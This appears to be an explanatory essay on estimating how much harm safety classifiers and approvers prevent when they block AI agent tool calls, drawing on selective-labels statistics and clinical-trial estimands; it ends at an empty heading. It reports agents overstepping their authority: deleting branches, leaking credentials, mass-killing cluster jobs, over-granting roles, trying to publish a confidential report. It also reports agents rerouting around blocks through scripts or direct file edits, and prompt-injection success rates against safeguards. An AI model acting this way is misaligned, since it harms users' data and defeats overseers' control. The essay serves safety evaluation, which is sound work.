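# Estimating the harm prevented by blocked AI agent actions when their outcomes are never observed

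## What a log of blocked actions leaves out

When a safeguard blocks an AI agent's proposed action, the consequences of that action never occur, so the harm prevented has to be estimated from other evidence. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. The same problem arises in bail, lending and medical testing.

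An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, send requests over a network or change a database. Each use of a tool is a tool call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the agent as selecting which functions to call, with what arguments and in what order, and uses "trace" for the resulting sequence of messages, calls and results. Some tool calls do damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives examples from the company's internal incident log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

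A safeguard is any rule, model or person that can stop a proposed action before it runs, and the approver is the person or system that decides on a particular action. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes a typical safeguard. It receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Only allowed actions run. Otherwise, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes something else from the same state.

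Automated approvers are now common. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making one the default for several paid plans in its coding agent, Claude Code (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

### Seven denials at OpenAI

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a designated part of the disk and run local commands. It needs approval for anything else, such as a network request or an edit elsewhere on the disk. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a second Codex agent decides whether to approve these actions. This reviewer gets a compact transcript of the session and the exact request. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, lists the main things the reviewer should block: sending secrets to untrusted destinations,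 probing for credentials, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) includes a snapshot of the system's use inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer path, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. OpenAI labels the snapshot illustrative and says the ratios depend on the use case, environment and sandbox settings.

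The log does not show what the seven blocked actions would have done. OpenAI (2026), in an account of how it runs Codex internally, lists events that Codex can export to a log, including user prompts, approval decisions, tool call results, and allowed or denied network requests. For an approved action, the log includes the result, and if something breaks later, an investigator can trace the damage back to the call. For a denied action, it includes only the request, the denial, and the reviewer's rationale, which is a prediction that nothing in the log tests. The log would look the same whether one of the seven would have wiped a directory that nobody had backed up or was a routine upload to a server that the reviewer did not recognize.

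The same gap appears outside safety. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a controller that skips tool calls that aren't worth making. The value of a call depends on how the session would go with it and without it, but logged sessions show only what happened, so *ToolGate* trains the controller on proxy labels.

Accounts of single blocks tend not to address whether the blocked action would have caused harm. Anthropic's August announcement describes three incidents that auto mode "prevented" inside the company. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Those commands would almost certainly have done harm. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An excessive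 grant does damage only if somebody later misuses it, and this one might have sat unused for years. Blocking it was sensible but may not have prevented any harm.

### Two outcomes for every action

The standard approach gives every proposed action two outcomes, which statisticians call potential outcomes. Y(run) is 1 if harm follows when the action runs and 0 otherwise. Y(block) is 1 if harm follows when the safeguard blocks the action and 0 otherwise. Both are defined for every action, but only one can be observed because an action either runs or is blocked.

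| | Y(run) | Y(block) |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action | observable | missing |
| Blocked action | missing | observable |

Some harm from allowed actions comes to light late or never, and the analyst has to decide beforehand what counts as harm and how long to wait for it. What a blocked action would have done if allowed can never be observed, however long the analyst waits.

Harm can still occur after an action is blocked, so Y(block) is not always 0. The agent keeps working and may reach the same end by another command, or the block itself may do harm, for instance by stopping an urgent repair. The effect of a single block is therefore the difference Y(run) − Y(block). It equals 1 when the block averted harm, −1 when the block caused harm, and 0 when harm would have occurred either way or not at all. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm by a comparison of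 the same form, between the outcomes of two actions open to a decision-maker, and points out that an action with the better average outcome can still leave a large share of individual cases worse off. A safeguard that reduces harm on average can likewise leave a large share of cases worse off.

Two quantities follow from the notation:

- Prevented harm is the sum of Y(run) − Y(block) over all blocked actions.
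- Block precision is the share of blocked actions with Y(run) = 1, that is, the share that would have caused harm if run.

Block precision can stay the same while prevented harm changes. In an invented example, two of the seven Codex denials stopped actions that would have caused harm, but after one of those two the agent did the same damage by another route. Block precision is 2/7, or 29%, and prevented harm is 2 − 1 = 1. If a third denial also delayed a harmless but urgent fix and an outage followed, prevented harm drops to 0 and block precision is still 29%.

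### The example log

Seven denials are too few to calculate with, so we use a larger, invented log, called "the example log" from here on. In one month, a safeguard reviews 100,000 actions, blocks 1,000 and lets 99,000 run. Of the executed actions, 198 cause harm. These figures don't come from a real deployment, but the safeguard's leniency (the share of actions it lets run) is 99%, roughly the approval rate of the Codex reviewer. We assume for now that every harm from an executed action is discovered.

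The harm rate among executed actions is 198 / 99,000, or 0.2%. Block precision could be anything. So could another quantity that people easily confuse with it, the share of harmful actions that the safeguard caught, often called recall. Block precision starts from the blocked actions and counts how many were harmful. Recall starts from the harmful actions and counts how many the safeguard blocked. Both need the number of blocked actions that would have caused harm, which the example log does not contain:

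| Blocked actions that would have caused harm (supposed) | Block precision | Share of harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10 of 208, or 5% |
| 100 | 10% | 100 of 298, or 34% |
| 500 | 50% | 500 of 698, or 72% |
| 900 | 90% | 900 of 1,098, or 82% |

Every row fits the example log equally well.

Developers publish recall figures from test sets in which the dangerous actions are already labeled. Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Converting either figure into block precision requires knowing how common dangerous actions are in ordinary use.

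The share of a classifier's blocks that stop dangerous actions depends on how common those actions are, even if the classifier stays the same. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, a classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of benign actions in real traffic. At those rates, if one in 100 of 100,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would block 830 dangerous actions and 396 benign ones, so 68% of its blocks would stop a dangerous action. That share would fall to 17% if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, and to 2% if one in 10,000 were. These percentages are not quite block precision, because the label "dangerous" is a judgment about an action, not an observed result. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

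### Noise and missing information

The estimate of the harm rate among executed actions is noisy, but more data would make it more precise. In the example log the rate is 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17% to 0.23%, and a log a hundred times as long would narrow that interval tenfold. Block precision, however, is unidentified, which means that the log does not determine it at any sample size. Because the log has no value of Y(run) for any blocked action, block precision can lie anywhere from 0 to 100%, whether there are 1,000 blocked actions or 100,000.

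*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) simulates doctors who choose patients for a definitive test partly on a clinical sign that a prediction model does not receive. The researchers calculated the model's risk scores directly from the simulation's known probabilities instead of from a sample, so the scores had no sampling error and were exactly right for tested patients. Once testing became selective enough, the scores were still misleading for untested patients.

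Estimating the harm of blocked actions from executed ones therefore requires assumptions, and most methods make the same two. One, called missing at random, is that blocked and executed actions with the same logged features carry the same risk. Logged features are everything recorded about an action before the decision, such as the command, its target and the user's request. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) describes the assumption in terms of information: once the logged features are known, whether an outcome was observed gives no further information about that outcome. The assumption fails if, say, a human approver allows a deletion because she knows that the database is a disposable copy, and nobody recorded that.

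Positivity, also called overlap, is the condition that every kind of action has some chance of being executed. A rule that always blocks one kind of action violates this condition. For example, Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve certain transfers of code or secrets to outside parties, so it leaves no executed transfers of that kind to compare with the blocked ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels even when every relevant factor is observed.

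Liu and colleagues show how assumptions affect what can be learned about the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness. If outcomes are missing at random and overlap holds, the data determine the trade-off exactly. But if the selection process is unrestricted, the data yield only a set of possibilities, which the researchers characterize for particular measures of accuracy and fairness. Economists call this second kind of result partial identification. Applied to a log of blocked actions, it gives bounds, which are the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and the analyst's assumptions.

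### Where the problem came from

The same problem occurs in medicine. Doctors learn for certain whether a patient has a disease only if they order the definitive test, and they order it mostly for patients who already look ill. Schubert and colleagues trace the literature on this "verification bias" to papers by Ransohoff and Feinstein in 1978 and by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Econometricians studied selectively observed data in the same period, and Liu and colleagues cite Heckman (1979) and Manski (1989) as forerunners. Lenders likewise have no repayment record for applicants they turned down, and a bank that declines a card payment as suspected fraud often never learns whether it was fraudulent.

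The name "selective labels" is more recent. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits it to Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists later work on the problem in hiring, child welfare, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

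D'Amour describes how, as a graduate student, he helped a microlending company evaluate a model on past decisions by its loan officers. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, repayment records showed whether the refusal was warranted, but when it would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check. Similarly, the example log can be used to identify which harms a stricter safeguard would have stopped among the 99,000 executed actions, but it has no outcomes for the additional actions that a more lenient safeguard would allow.

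In D'Amour's loan example, the analysis can ignore the outcome of a refusal because an applicant who gets no loan cannot default on it. An agent, however, keeps running after a safeguard blocks its action and can still cause harm, so the estimate has to include Y(block), the outcome when the action is blocked.

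## How far simple estimates go wrong

There are two quick ways to estimate prevented harm from a log. The block count treats every blocked action as one harm prevented. In the example log, the invented month with 1,000 blocked and 99,000 executed actions, it gives 1,000. The executed-rate estimate applies the 0.2% harm rate among executed actions to the blocked ones, which gives 2. The two estimates differ by a factor of 500, although both use correct numbers from the same log.

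### The size of the error

Each estimate amounts to an assumption about block precision. The block count assumes 100%, meaning that the safeguard never stops a harmless action. The executed-rate estimate assumes 0.2%, which would be right if the safeguard chose what to block by lottery. Both also assume that no harm follows a block, so that Y(block) is always 0. Keeping that last assumption for now makes the error easy to derive. Let N be the number of blocked actions, a the assumed harm rate among them and p the true one. The estimate is N × a and true prevented harm is N × p, so:

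error = N × (a − p)

In the example log, N is 1,000, and the errors depend on a true rate that nobody knows:

| True harm rate among blocked actions (supposed) | True prevented harm | Error of the block count | Error of the executed-rate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | +998 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | +990 | −8 |
| 10% | 100 | +900 | −98 |
| 50% | 500 | +500 | −498 |
| 90% | 900 | +100 | −898 |

The two errors are always 998 apart, so at least one of the estimates is off by 499 or more. With ten times as many blocked actions at the same rates, each error is ten times as large.

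The executed-rate estimate is too low whenever the safeguard is any good, because a good safeguard moves harmful actions out of the executed group and into the blocked group. Let R be the share of harmful actions that the safeguard blocks, and F the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Among H harmful and B harmless actions, the odds of harm are HR to BF in the blocked group and H(1 − R) to B(1 − F) in the executed group. Dividing one by the other gives:

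odds of harm if blocked ÷ odds of harm if executed = [R ÷ (1 − R)] ÷ [F ÷ (1 − F)]

H and B cancel, so the result doesn't depend on how common harmful actions are. The ratio is 1 only when R equals F, meaning the safeguard blocks harmful and harmless actions at the same rate. If it blocks harmful actions at a higher rate, the blocked group is riskier.

Suppose the safeguard in the example log catches half of all harmful actions. It then blocked 198 of them, the same number it missed, so the estimate of 2 is too low by a factor of 99. A better safeguard might also block 1,000 actions but catch 390 of the 396 harmful ones. Prevented harm would nearly double, but the harm rate among executed actions would drop to 6 in 99,000, so the executed-rate estimate would fall from 2 to 0.06. A perfect safeguard would leave no harm among executed actions, so the estimate would be zero.

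The block count errs in the other direction, since every needless block raises it. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, uses a two-stage classifier. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower reasoning step makes the final decision on any action the filter flags. Anthropic reports that the filter alone blocks 8.5% of benign actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones, while the two stages together block 0.4% and miss 17%. If 100 of 100,000 actions were dangerous, the filter alone would make about 8,585 blocks and the full classifier about 483. Measured by block count, the filter alone would appear to prevent almost 18 times as much harm, although it would stop only about ten more dangerous actions (93 against 83).

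Companies sometimes treat blocked actions as evidence of benefit. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial by the classifier, and called this "evidence it's doing real work". That may be true, but false positives alone could produce the same figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless tool calls has a 10% chance of at least one denial if the errors are independent.

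### What the 0.4% and the 17% measure

The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, so it represents roughly 40 blocks. Anthropic does not report how it established that the calls were benign. If it treated the whole sample as benign, it counted any justified blocks among the 40 as errors, and the true error rate is a little lower. Either way, the figure is good evidence that auto mode seldom interrupts work like that of Anthropic's staff.

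The 17% is weaker evidence because it rests on only 52 cases of Claude overstepping, which Anthropic calls "overeager" actions. The classifier missed about nine of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

The interval also leaves out error from how the cases were selected. An overeager action entered the set only if a person noticed it, by denying it at the time or flagging it afterwards. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions that people overlook, its true miss rate is above 17%. For example, if people notice half of all overeager actions, and the classifier misses 17% of those and 50% of the rest, its overall miss rate is about 34%. The bias could also run the other way, because some of the actions people notice are unusually hard for a classifier to catch. An employee may deny the deletion of a branch because she knows that a colleague still needs it.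 One remedy is to search ordinary traffic for cases that nobody reported. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among the company's checks on its monitors.

The label "overeager" also depends on whether the user consented to the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but accepted something in the session as permission. For instance, a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) does not mention force-pushing, which overwrites a branch's history. A force-push after that request counts as overeager even if the overwritten history was worthless.

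Applying these rates to another log can produce contradictory estimates. In the example log, a false-positive rate of 0.4% implies about 397 harmless blocks, which leaves 603 harmful ones and a block precision of 60%. A miss rate of 17% implies that the 198 harms among executed actions are 17% of a total of 1,165. The other 967 would be among the blocked actions, for a precision of 97%. Both calculations are correct, so the two rates can't both hold in this log. The miss rate is also too uncertain to determine precision. A miss rate of 30% would give a precision of 46%, while 9% would require about 2,000 harmful blocks, twice the number of blocks in the log.

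### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic's August announcement also compares actual harm in manually approved and auto mode sessions. The company took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. At 7 or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher for manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

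These harms came from actions that ran. The comparison supports the claim that, among flagged sessions from these accounts, serious unrequested harm was 2.6 times as common under manual approval. It doesn't show what share of auto mode's blocks were justified.

Extending the result to all sessions requires knowing how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode, which Anthropic does not report. If the pipeline flagged 100 of 10,000 sessions under manual approval and 300 of 10,000 under auto mode, the published percentages would give about 6 harmful sessions under manual approval and 7 under auto mode. Auto mode's advantage disappears once the pipeline flags its sessions 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions. That could happen if auto mode sessions are longer and contain more for the pipeline to flag. But longer sessions also have more chances to go wrong, so a comparison per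 action might favor auto mode even more strongly than Anthropic's comparison per session.

Users also chose their own mode. *Choose a permission mode*, in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and auto mode for long tasks. The August announcement also advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who follow this advice use manual approval for the work most capable of production-level harm, so manual approval would show more such harm even if both modes were equally safe. Careful users may also prefer manual approval, which would make it look safer. The study with 1,053 testers avoids this problem because people and the classifier judged the same commands.

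Repeating the comparison today would involve a different group of users, because auto mode is now the default in Claude Code. Most people who work under manual approval either chose it deliberately or work for a company that set it for them.

### Three incidents

Anthropic's three "prevented" incidents, which are a different kind of evidence, were the mass shutdown on a cluster, the excessive billing role, and an attempted leak. In the attempted leak, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude asked the user what to do.

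The leak would have done harm if the report was confidential and an outsider found it before anyone took it down, which is likely but not certain. The shutdown alone makes it very probable that auto mode has prevented at least one serious harm inside Anthropic. But the three incidents don't show how often blocks prevent harm, because the company picked them as illustrations and did not say how many blocks it picked them from.

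### A test with known authorization

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, avoided the problem of unknown labels by building a test with answers fixed in advance. They wrote 128 requests of four kinds: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they covered and how much was at stake. In a typical request, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". A mechanical rule based on the ticket number, owner and environment determines which jobs the user has authorized the agent to touch. Those jobs are placed next to similar ones that the agent must leave alone.

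The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 under auto mode in isolated containers and extracted 253 actions that changed something. A second model compared each action with the authorized targets, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. Auto mode blocked 27 unauthorized actions and 22 authorized ones, and let through 115 unauthorized and 89 authorized ones. By this standard, 27 of the 49 blocks (55%) were justified.

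Because the labels exist for blocked and executed actions alike, the test offers a rare chance to check both quick estimates, with "unauthorized" in place of "harmful":

| Kind of request | Blocks | Unauthorized actions among them | Share of blocks justified | Executed-rate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 21 | 15 | 71% | 5 |
| Deleting stored files | 7 | 6 | 86% | 7 |
| Deleting branches | 7 | 5 | 71% | 5 |
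| Restarting services | 14 | 1 | 7% | 1 |
| All | 49 | 27 | 55% | 28 |

The block count, 49, is too high by 22. The executed-rate estimate for the whole test is almost exactly right because auto mode failed to separate unauthorized actions from authorized ones. It blocked 19.0% of the unauthorized actions and 19.8% of the authorized ones, so R and F were nearly equal and the blocked group was no worse than the executed group. The 55% precision therefore mostly reflects the proportion of unauthorized actions in the test, which was 56%. In ordinary use, where such actions are far rarer, a safeguard that discriminated this poorly would have a precision close to zero.

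When the agent was cancelling jobs, auto mode did distinguish between unauthorized and authorized actions. It blocked 47% of unauthorized actions and 11% of authorized ones, and the executed-rate estimate was a third of the true number.

Part of the weak overall result comes from actions that auto mode never reviewed. It lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without a check, because version control records changes. In the test, some of those files held the list of jobs or stored objects, and an agent that couldn't find the usual command often edited the list directly. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unauthorized. Even among the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed, it blocked about the same share of authorized actions (32%) as unauthorized ones (30%).

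Raising the stakes made the classifier stricter but not more accurate. It made 14 blocks in low-risk environments, 57% of them justified, and 35 in high-risk environments, 54% of them justified. Someone who counted blocks would conclude that auto mode had prevented two and a half times as much harm in the high-risk environments. Repeated attempts at the same command also inflate the number of unjustified blocks, particularly for service restarts.

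Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81% miss rate with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases arose by accident in everyday work, while the benchmark deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. The benchmark also covers one model and one version of the classifier, as of April 2026.

### Unauthorized is not the same as harmful

An agent that deletes a colleague's branch without permission does no damage if the colleague had already merged the work and forgotten about the branch. Anthropic's reasons for blocking the actions in its incident log are mostly about what might be true. For example, an agent told to "cancel my job" chose the closest match by name, and the classifier would block this because the job could have belonged to someone else. If the job was the user's, the block was reasonable but prevented no harm.

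Authorized actions can also do harm. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also replaced the code in a source file with a comment. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. If auto mode had blocked either command, a test based on authorization would have counted the block as a mistake.

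Ji and colleagues found that 27 of 49 blocks (55%) stopped unauthorized actions. Some of those 27 actions may have been harmless, and some of the other 22 may have been harmful. Recall figures also depend on whether actions are labeled by authorization or by harm. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections (instructions planted in material the agent reads) that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The researchers explain that Auto-review allowed those additional cases mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and that they often agreed with that rating.

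### Running the same tasks without the safeguard

In a test environment, researchers can run the same tasks with and without the safeguard and compare the results, so they don't need to label individual blocks. Anthropic commissioned such a comparison from the firm Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Successful attacks fell from 137 to 42, so the Auto-review mode as a whole, including its sandbox, prevented 95 in this test. OpenAI released a newer version shortly before Anthropic published the result, so the current figure may differ. Against Anthropic's latest models, 0.09% of attacks succeeded with no safeguard and none with auto mode, so auto mode could prevent very little harm in this test, however many actions it blocked.

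Synthetic attacks like these don't give a rate for ordinary use. In a separate two-week exercise, the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic.

Ji and colleagues also ran their 128 requests with all permission checks off. The agent safely completed about 38 tasks (29.7%) without auto mode and 42 (32.8%) with it. The difference of four could be chance, since each request was run only once, and it is far smaller than the 27 justified blocks. A session in which auto mode stopped one unauthorized action could still fail because another got through, or because auto mode also stopped an authorized action the task needed.

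## Defining the missing outcome when the agent carries on

A block rarely ends an agent's work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a design in which an agent that makes a call the current mode forbids is told that permission was denied, that it may try other tools, and that the decision belongs to the user. The agent may then repeat the call, ask the user, stop, or reroute, which means trying to reach the same end by another action. The new action can be safe or just as harmful. In OpenAI's snapshot, four of seven denials led to a safer path.

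How often each of these happens depends partly on the safeguard's design. *OSGuard* allows at most three proposals from the same state and then ends the task as a failure. The wording of the denial also matters. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard that checks each call against formally written rules. When the denial message included only the fact that the call had not run, the agent immediately repeated the call in 30% of cases, and LeanGuard denied it again. When the message also included the broken rule and a hint, the agent repeated the call in 22% of cases.

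Prevented harm depends on Y(block), the harm that follows a block, so the analyst has to decide how far into the agent's later work to look.

### Three questions about one block

Suppose an agent that is clearing disk space tries to delete a folder holding a customer's only backups. The safeguard blocks the call, the agent repeats it, and the safeguard blocks it again. The agent then empties the folder with a script that the safeguard does not recognize as a deletion. Whether the safeguard prevented harm depends on the question:

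| Question | Harm that counts | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| What would this call have done? | Harm from the call itself | Whether to change a rule or an approver's threshold |
| What would this attempt at a goal have done? | Harm from any call toward the same end | How much harm to credit to the blocks |
| How would the whole task have ended? | All harm by the end of the task, along with any work left undone | Whether to use the safeguard, or which one to choose |

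At the call level, both blocks were right, because either deletion would have destroyed the backups. At the attempt level, the safeguard prevented nothing, because the backups were lost anyway. At the task level, the result also depends on whether the agent freed the disk space and whether it broke anything else.

The call is the right level for judging an approver, who decides on one call at a time and can't know what the agent will try next. A blocked call does nothing by itself, so Y(block) is 0 at this level and the average of Y(run) is block precision. But adding up calls overstates the harm prevented. The two blocked deletions would count as two prevented harms, even though the folder can be lost only once.

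If an analyst records the outcome of a whole task only as "harm" or "no harm", a task in which the agent later breaks something unrelated counts as harm whether or not the safeguard stopped an earlier disaster. The analyst should therefore count the harms or grade their severity.

The effects of a safeguard's individual blocks also don't add up to the effect of the whole safeguard. Suppose an agent tries to copy a password into a shared folder and would then publish the folder. If the safeguard had allowed the copy, it would have blocked the publication, so blocking the copy made no difference to whether the password leaked. Without any safeguard, the password would have leaked. The effect of one block is defined with the safeguard left on for the rest of the task, but deciding whether to deploy the safeguard requires comparing the whole task with it on and with it off.

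### How clinical trials handle later events

Drug trials face a similar difficulty. A patient assigned to a drug may stop taking it, add another medicine or die before the final measurement. The term for these in FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), international guidance that the US drug regulator adopted, is "intercurrent events". They occur after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. The guidance, which is not binding, recommends that researchers define the effect they want to estimate, called the estimand, before they choose a method, and it lists five strategies for dealing with such events. Each has a counterpart for blocked actions:

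| Strategy | In a trial | After a block |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's outcome whatever else the patient took | Count later harm, including harm from reroutes |
| Hypothetical | Ask what would have happened without the event | Ask what harm would have followed if the agent had not rerouted |
| Composite | Make the event part of the outcome, such as counting withdrawal for side effects as failure | Count abandoning legitimate work as a bad outcome |
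| While on treatment | Count outcomes only up to the event | Count harm only until the agent's next proposal |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would, or would not, have the event | Study only actions that the agent would reroute if blocked |

For prevented harm, the treatment policy strategy is the natural choice because a company cares whether its data survived, not which command destroyed it. The strategy also has lighter data requirements, since the log records the agent's later actions. Another reason to choose it is that nobody can list every possible reroute beforehand. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a set of queries about the guidance, records some practitioners' view that treatment policy can cover unidentified events, whereas the other strategies require each event to be named.

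The hypothetical strategy is useful for narrower decisions, but the scenario must be specified exactly. FDA points out that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that none was available or that the patient did not need any. Similarly, "if the agent had not rerouted" could mean that no other tool could reach the target or that the agent accepted the refusal. Estimates for the first scenario show what the company would gain by closing off other tools, and those for the second show what it would gain by training the agent to stop.

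When an action was executed, a log can't show whether the agent would have rerouted if the safeguard had blocked it. An analyst using the principal stratum strategy might mistakenly compare blocked actions with executed actions that happened to precede a similar call, which would mix the effect of the block with differences between the two groups.

FDA also separates intercurrent events, such as a patient switching drugs, from missing data, such as when a patient leaves the study. Similarly, the definition of the outcome should account for reroutes, while a session whose log stops before the damage could appear is a missing-data problem. When researchers use the treatment policy strategy, FDA suggests also analyzing the intercurrent event. For a safeguard, that means publishing the reroute rate next to the estimate of prevented harm.

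### A rule for grouping repeated attempts

Counting by attempt requires a rule for deciding which calls belong together. A workable one has four parts:

- Two calls belong to the same attempt if they come from the same task and would have the same effect on the same target, whichever tools they use.
- Executed calls count as well as blocked ones, so a reroute that succeeds belongs to the attempt it completes.
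- An attempt ends when the effect occurs, when the user gives a new instruction about the target, or when the task ends.
- Each attempt counts as at most one prevented harm, however many blocks it contains.

Under this rule, the two blocked deletions and the script that emptied the folder count as one attempt. An agent that fails to post a confidential report on one public site and then tries another has also made one attempt, since either post would make the report public. If it then deletes an unrelated database, that is a new attempt.

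Whoever groups the calls should not know which ones led to harm. Otherwise they can easily merge the harmless repeats and keep the harmful ones apart, which inflates precision. Agents repeat executed commands too, so the same grouping rule must apply to executed actions before anyone compares their harm rate with that of blocked actions.

Repeated attempts at the same action can make up a large part of a log. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. When its denials gave no feedback, LeanGuard blocked 983 calls for 620 distinct actions. The 2-billion-parameter model made 271 of those calls, for 141 actions. When the denials included feedback, the total for all five models fell to 719 calls and 526 actions. The rules were the same in both conditions, so counting blocked calls as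 prevented harm would make the safeguard seem 27% less useful with feedback.

### Why 983 blocks and 33 forbidden changes differ

Sankar and colleagues also ran the tasks with no safeguard, then checked the recorded calls against the same rules. They found at least 33 forbidden calls that had run and changed something, across 28 of 1,390 runs. Repetition explains part of the gap between 983 and 33, but 620 distinct actions is still almost 19 times as many as 33.

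Many of the forbidden calls would have failed anyway. In the runs without a safeguard, 312 calls were invalid, for example because they named a tool the agent didn't have or left out a required field, and none of them changed anything. Invalid calls were equally common when LeanGuard was on, making up 551 of the 1,702 calls it stopped across its two conditions. Nearly all of these 551 were attempts by telecom agents to use tools on the customer's own device. Y(run) is 0 for invalid calls, regardless of what the rules forbid.

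Other forbidden calls, such as looking up a record before confirming who the customer was, would have run without changing anything. In the unguarded runs, only 17 of the 187 calls that came too early or out of order changed the state of the system. A premature lookup can still expose private data, so an analyst who counts privacy breaches as harm would get a higher figure than 33.

The count of 33 is also a minimum. LeanGuard requires the customer's consent for many changes, but the researchers could not check consent from the recordings of unguarded runs. LeanGuard stopped 338 calls for making changes without confirmation, so some similar changes probably went uncounted when it was off. The unguarded count also excludes two LeanGuard rules that are stricter than the benchmark's policy, which account for another 164 stopped calls.

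The 3.4% obtained by dividing 33 by 983 is not block precision, because the numerator comes from different runs than the denominator and leaves out an unknown number of changes made without consent. The numerator also counts forbidden changes, some of which may have done no damage.

It is also impossible to match a block in one condition to a change in the other, because the researchers ran each task only once per condition. Both the agent's choices and the simulated customer's replies varied randomly, so two runs of a task could diverge before any block. For the largest model, the two LeanGuard conditions had different results on 73 tasks, and on 51 of those neither run contained a denial. These chance differences tend to average out over 1,390 runs, so the totals are still comparable. In a separate test on attacks, the researchers started both conditions from the same saved state and had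 the models always pick the most likely next word. In 82.8% of pairs, the transcripts were then identical up to the first call that LeanGuard would stop. Re-running an agent from a saved state makes it possible to study individual blocks.

Over whole tasks, the number of runs with a violation fell by much less than the 983 blocks, and fewer tasks were completed. A language model acting as judge found a violation of the benchmark's policy in 131 of 1,346 unguarded runs and in 75 of 1,346 runs with bare denials, a reduction of 56. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%, or about 53 fewer completed tasks out of 1,390. With feedback, success was 70.9%, and the difference from unguarded runs could be chance. The judge's counts are approximate because it sometimes lacked evidence that LeanGuard had, and it graded some of its own runs.

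This drawback arises partly because most denied calls had an acceptable version. Of 1,613 denials under the rules, 153 concerned something the policy ruled out altogether and 191 concerned something already done. The other 1,269 needed different values, a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval. But agents rarely found the fix. They later completed 34 of the 620 blocked actions properly (5.5%) with bare denials, and 48 of 526 (9.1%) with feedback.

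### When calls and tasks give different answers

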